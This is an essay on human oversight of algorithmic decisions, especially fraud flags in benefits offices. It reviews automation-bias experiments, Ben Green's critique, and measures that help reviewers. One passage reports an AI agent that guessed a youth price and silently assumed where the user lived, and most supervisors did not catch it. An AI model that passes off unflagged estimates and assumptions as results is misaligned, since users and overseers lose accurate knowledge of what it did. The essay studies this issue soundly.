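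Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. On 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 19% with a wrong one. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and on those a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

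By these figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise average accuracy on the 35 questions. An agency that looked only at the average could therefore be satisfied with a tool that regularly led its staff to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have been correct.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They seem to have relied on a general willingness to trust the chatbot because they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

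Expertise helps reviewers catch a system's errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made participants less accurate than they were without it.

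The first ten suggestions the system gave the radiologists were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A fraud model in daily use might be right hundreds of times in a row, which could make its next mistake even harder for a reviewer to notice.

Newer AI systems carry out whole tasks, so a person may have to review a series of steps as well as the final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study, people supervised an AI agent that operated a computer for them. In six attempts at one task, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none worked out the right price. Only two noticed that the agent had also assumed the user did not live in Washington. Michigan created a similar problem when it averaged quarterly wages, because this filled a gap in the data with a plausible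 number that a reviewer had no obvious reason to question.

One trial with real patients suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes that physicians wrote with and without the chatbot's help, and could not reliably tell them apart. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. They could also question and examine their patients, so they didn't have to rely on the chatbot for the facts. But the comparison measured copying, and physicians who write in their own words may still adopt a chatbot's mistaken conclusion.

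### Judging before seeing the output

An office could try to prevent automation bias by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw ratings from a supposed AI system, and its rating in the third case contradicted the testimony. Half saw the AI's rating before giving their own. The other half gave their own rating first and could confirm or change it after seeing the AI's.

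In the third case, 66% of those who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But this advantage largely disappeared once the first group also saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

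Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's mistake, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". The wrong rating seems to have made people doubt their own reading of the evidence without persuading them of the opposite. A caseworker who must either confirm or clear a fraud flag has no middle option, so it is hard to know which she would choose if she had the same doubt.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer testimony and had similar results. People who judged a case before seeing the AI's rating put innocent defendants' probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen a wrong AI rating. But when they confirmed or modified the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

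Earlier studies were more encouraging. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a forecast before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong AI advice about food, though they still followed some of it. The tasks were quite different, which may explain the conflicting results.

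If reviewers can change their first judgment after seeing the system's output, a system error can lead them to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that an independent auditor or committee should settle disagreements. If reviewers' first judgments differed from the model's on a quarter of 600 daily flags, someone would have to settle 150 cases a day. That is expensive, but those cases are probably the ones that most need a second person.

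### When reviewers make good advice worse

A reviewer who can correct mistakes can also change correct results into wrong ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, while others could adjust it.

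People who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time and were slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. They adjusted the least accurate estimates less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. They were still more confident in their predictions than people who could not adjust the estimates.

The loss of accuracy was small, and the task was hard. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used, and nobody told them how their earlier predictions had turned out. When a student did far better than her profile suggested, they could not have known it from the profile. The bus driver's case is easier because a reviewer only has to open her pay slip to see that it contradicts the wage record.

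Experienced decision-makers can also do worse than the system they oversee. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommended release or detention. The judges used their own judgment, overriding 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

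The researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if each judge had released the same share of defendants but followed the algorithm's ranking. About 90% of the judges did worse than this, and most of their overrides were no better than random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer people in the following days or weeks of work.

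The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they put more weight on things the algorithm did not consider, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. Forcing every judge to follow the algorithm would probably have improved the average decision but lost the best judges' corrections. A court or agency would do better to find out whose overrides are good and what information those judges or reviewers use.

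The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicant they chose performed well or repaid a loan. One group worked alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

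The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Working alone, they had slightly favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. A system can therefore bias the decisions of people who often ignore it, because a small influence repeated over many choices changes who gets the job or loan.

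The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount whether they used either AI or no AI. This limits what a fair system can achieve if reviewers are free to override it for bad reasons. In a University of Washington experiment with simulated hiring advice, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people's choices matched the AI's bias more closely, so the influence of biased advice seems to vary with the task.

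### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He wrote that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate without fixing them, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

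The argument about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch most errors. Suppose an office without software investigates 200 people a year and wrongly finds that 20 of them committed fraud. It then buys a model that flags 1,000 people a year, 300 of them wrongly, and wins approval for it by promising that staff will review every flag. If the reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, which would be a good result by the standard of these experiments, the office still wrongly accuses 120 people a year, six times as many as before.

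But if the office would have used the model anyway, reviewers who catch even one wrong flag in ten spare 30 of those 300 people. Whether a weak review step does more good than harm depends partly on what the agency would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. That process might well have stopped Michigan from treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, since the problem was visible in the rule itself. It would be much less likely to catch the bus driver's employer entering three months' pay in the wrong field, because someone has to look at her file to find that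 error. Approval in advance therefore can't replace individual review in cases that depend on a person's own facts.

His claim about people's abilities is right about the typical reviewer in most of these experiments but too pessimistic as a general rule. The best tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and in other studies reviewers improved when they had better tools. An agency that wants to rely on its reviewers should have to show that they perform well. The reviewers' own assessments should not be enough, because Sele and Chugunova's participants became more confident as they became less accurate.

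A different reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, argues that it also serves fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. A claimant may value having someone listen to her even if the result stays the same. But this is a much stronger argument for a conversation with a caseworker than for having an employee she never meets confirm flags.

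### What helps reviewers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI models use other software, summarises earlier research with people. That research found that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce this overreliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. For example, a caseworker can't check "High risk, 94% confidence", but if the system shows "Employer reported $3,600 for March, see page 2", she can find the record and compare it with the pay slip in a minute.

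*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports this with a study of debt cases. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but someone should still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. People in the study did this check with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. The assistant raised their accuracy by 6% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. The task resembles the review that Michigan's claimants needed when they didn't answer, because the reviewer has to test an accusation that nobody has contested. But the averages don't show how often people accepted the assistant's mistakes, which is the main worry about using an assistant to review fraud flags.

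In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task were less likely to adopt an AI's bias when warned that it could make mistakes. By contrast, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that one AI took gender and nationality into account, yet followed it as readily as the other AI. Gosciak and colleagues point out that warnings may also make people distrust correct output. The AI Act's requirement to enable awareness of automation bias therefore probably needs support from other measures.

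**More time per case.** Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's observation that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Reviewers with fewer cases would presumably catch more errors, but none of the experiments on people described above varied the number of cases. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which a model checked drafts where the experimenter had planted wrong figures. The experiment limited how many figures the model could look up. With one lookup per draft it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a mistake, it corrected the mistake.

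People get tired and bored, so they would probably do worse. But the result suggests how a caseload limit might work. If a caseworker has time to open only one of nine documents, she will miss most mistakes even if she reads that document perfectly. The extra time from a caseload limit is useful only if she spends it opening the other eight.

**Planted test cases.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers' training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. An office that also adds fictitious files to the normal queue, as in the earlier example of 600 flags a day, should include both correct and mistaken flags, so that a reviewer can't score perfectly by rejecting every flag.

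Suppose reviewers reject 40 of 60 planted wrong fraud flags (67%) and 12 of 60 planted correct ones (20%). If 10% of the office's 600 daily flags are wrong, then at those rates the reviewers would clear about 40 innocent people a day and 108 who had committed fraud. Whether that is acceptable is a policy choice, but the office can't make it sensibly if it has measured only how often reviewers reject wrong flags.

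In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions and the AI's were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The evidence that feedback improves review is mostly indirect. Gosciak and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and others in which an AI tool improved people's accuracy only when they had a realistic idea of how well it performed. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study clearly did not have a realistic idea of how well their tool performed.

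Appeals give benefits offices some feedback, but only on one side. A reviewer may learn that a judge cleared someone she had found to have committed fraud, but people she wrongly clears have no reason to appeal, and most of those she wrongly accuses may not appeal either. Re-examining a random sample of both upheld and cleared flags, and telling her the results, would help her judge more accurately how often she makes each kind of error.

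**Freedom to disagree.** Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they notice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a mistake is easier to defend if the algorithm made it too. The consultants' proposal for Michigan would have made disagreement harder by requiring a manager's approval. *Data Governance* recommends instead that, where managers judge reviewers by how many cases they complete, overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career.

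Concern about what colleagues think could lead reviewers either to accept a system's decisions or to reverse them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that someone who always follows an AI may look lazy, while someone who rarely does may seem resistant to new technology. Reviewers might therefore reverse a few flags just to appear independent, so an office shouldn't set a target for reversals.

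### From the laboratory to a benefits office

These experiments differ from benefits work, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to any particular office. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had relevant experience, but they answered questions about rules, usually in under a minute, and 37% failed an attention check. In a multiple-choice test, someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can also choose another wrong answer, whereas rejecting a wrong fraud flag clears the person. Agudo and colleagues' participants were members of the public judging fictional defendants. The bail judges made real decisions, but they had to predict what people would do, while a fraud reviewer mainly has to establish what someone earned and intended.

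A fraud reviewer can also ask for more evidence, which the participants in most of these studies could not do. She might call the claimant, get weekly wages from the employer or find a returned letter in the file. This could make her much better at catching mistakes than a student looking at a fixed profile, if the office gives her the time. Real consequences might make her more careful too, but a long queue and pressure to finish it could have the opposite effect.

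Agudo and colleagues contrast their laboratory results with officials' use of RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. In the first experiment, only 17% of participants accepted the AI's wrong rating. The officials' and participants' rates are not directly comparable, because the officials' rate covers all of the tool's ratings, including the correct ones. Still, the contrast suggests that people may defer more when they use a system every day as part of their job.

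A benefits office could test whether its reviewers catch more errors when they judge a case before seeing the model's score. It could randomly assign half of 1,000 flagged cases to reviewers who see the score immediately and half to reviewers who must record a judgment first. Experienced staff would then re-examine every case without knowing the score or the earlier decision, and the office would not stop any payments until they had finished. If 30% of the flags were wrong, each group would contain about 150 mistakes, enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 40% of them from reviewers who catch 60%. At 25 minutes a case, the re-examination would take a team of 12 about five working days.
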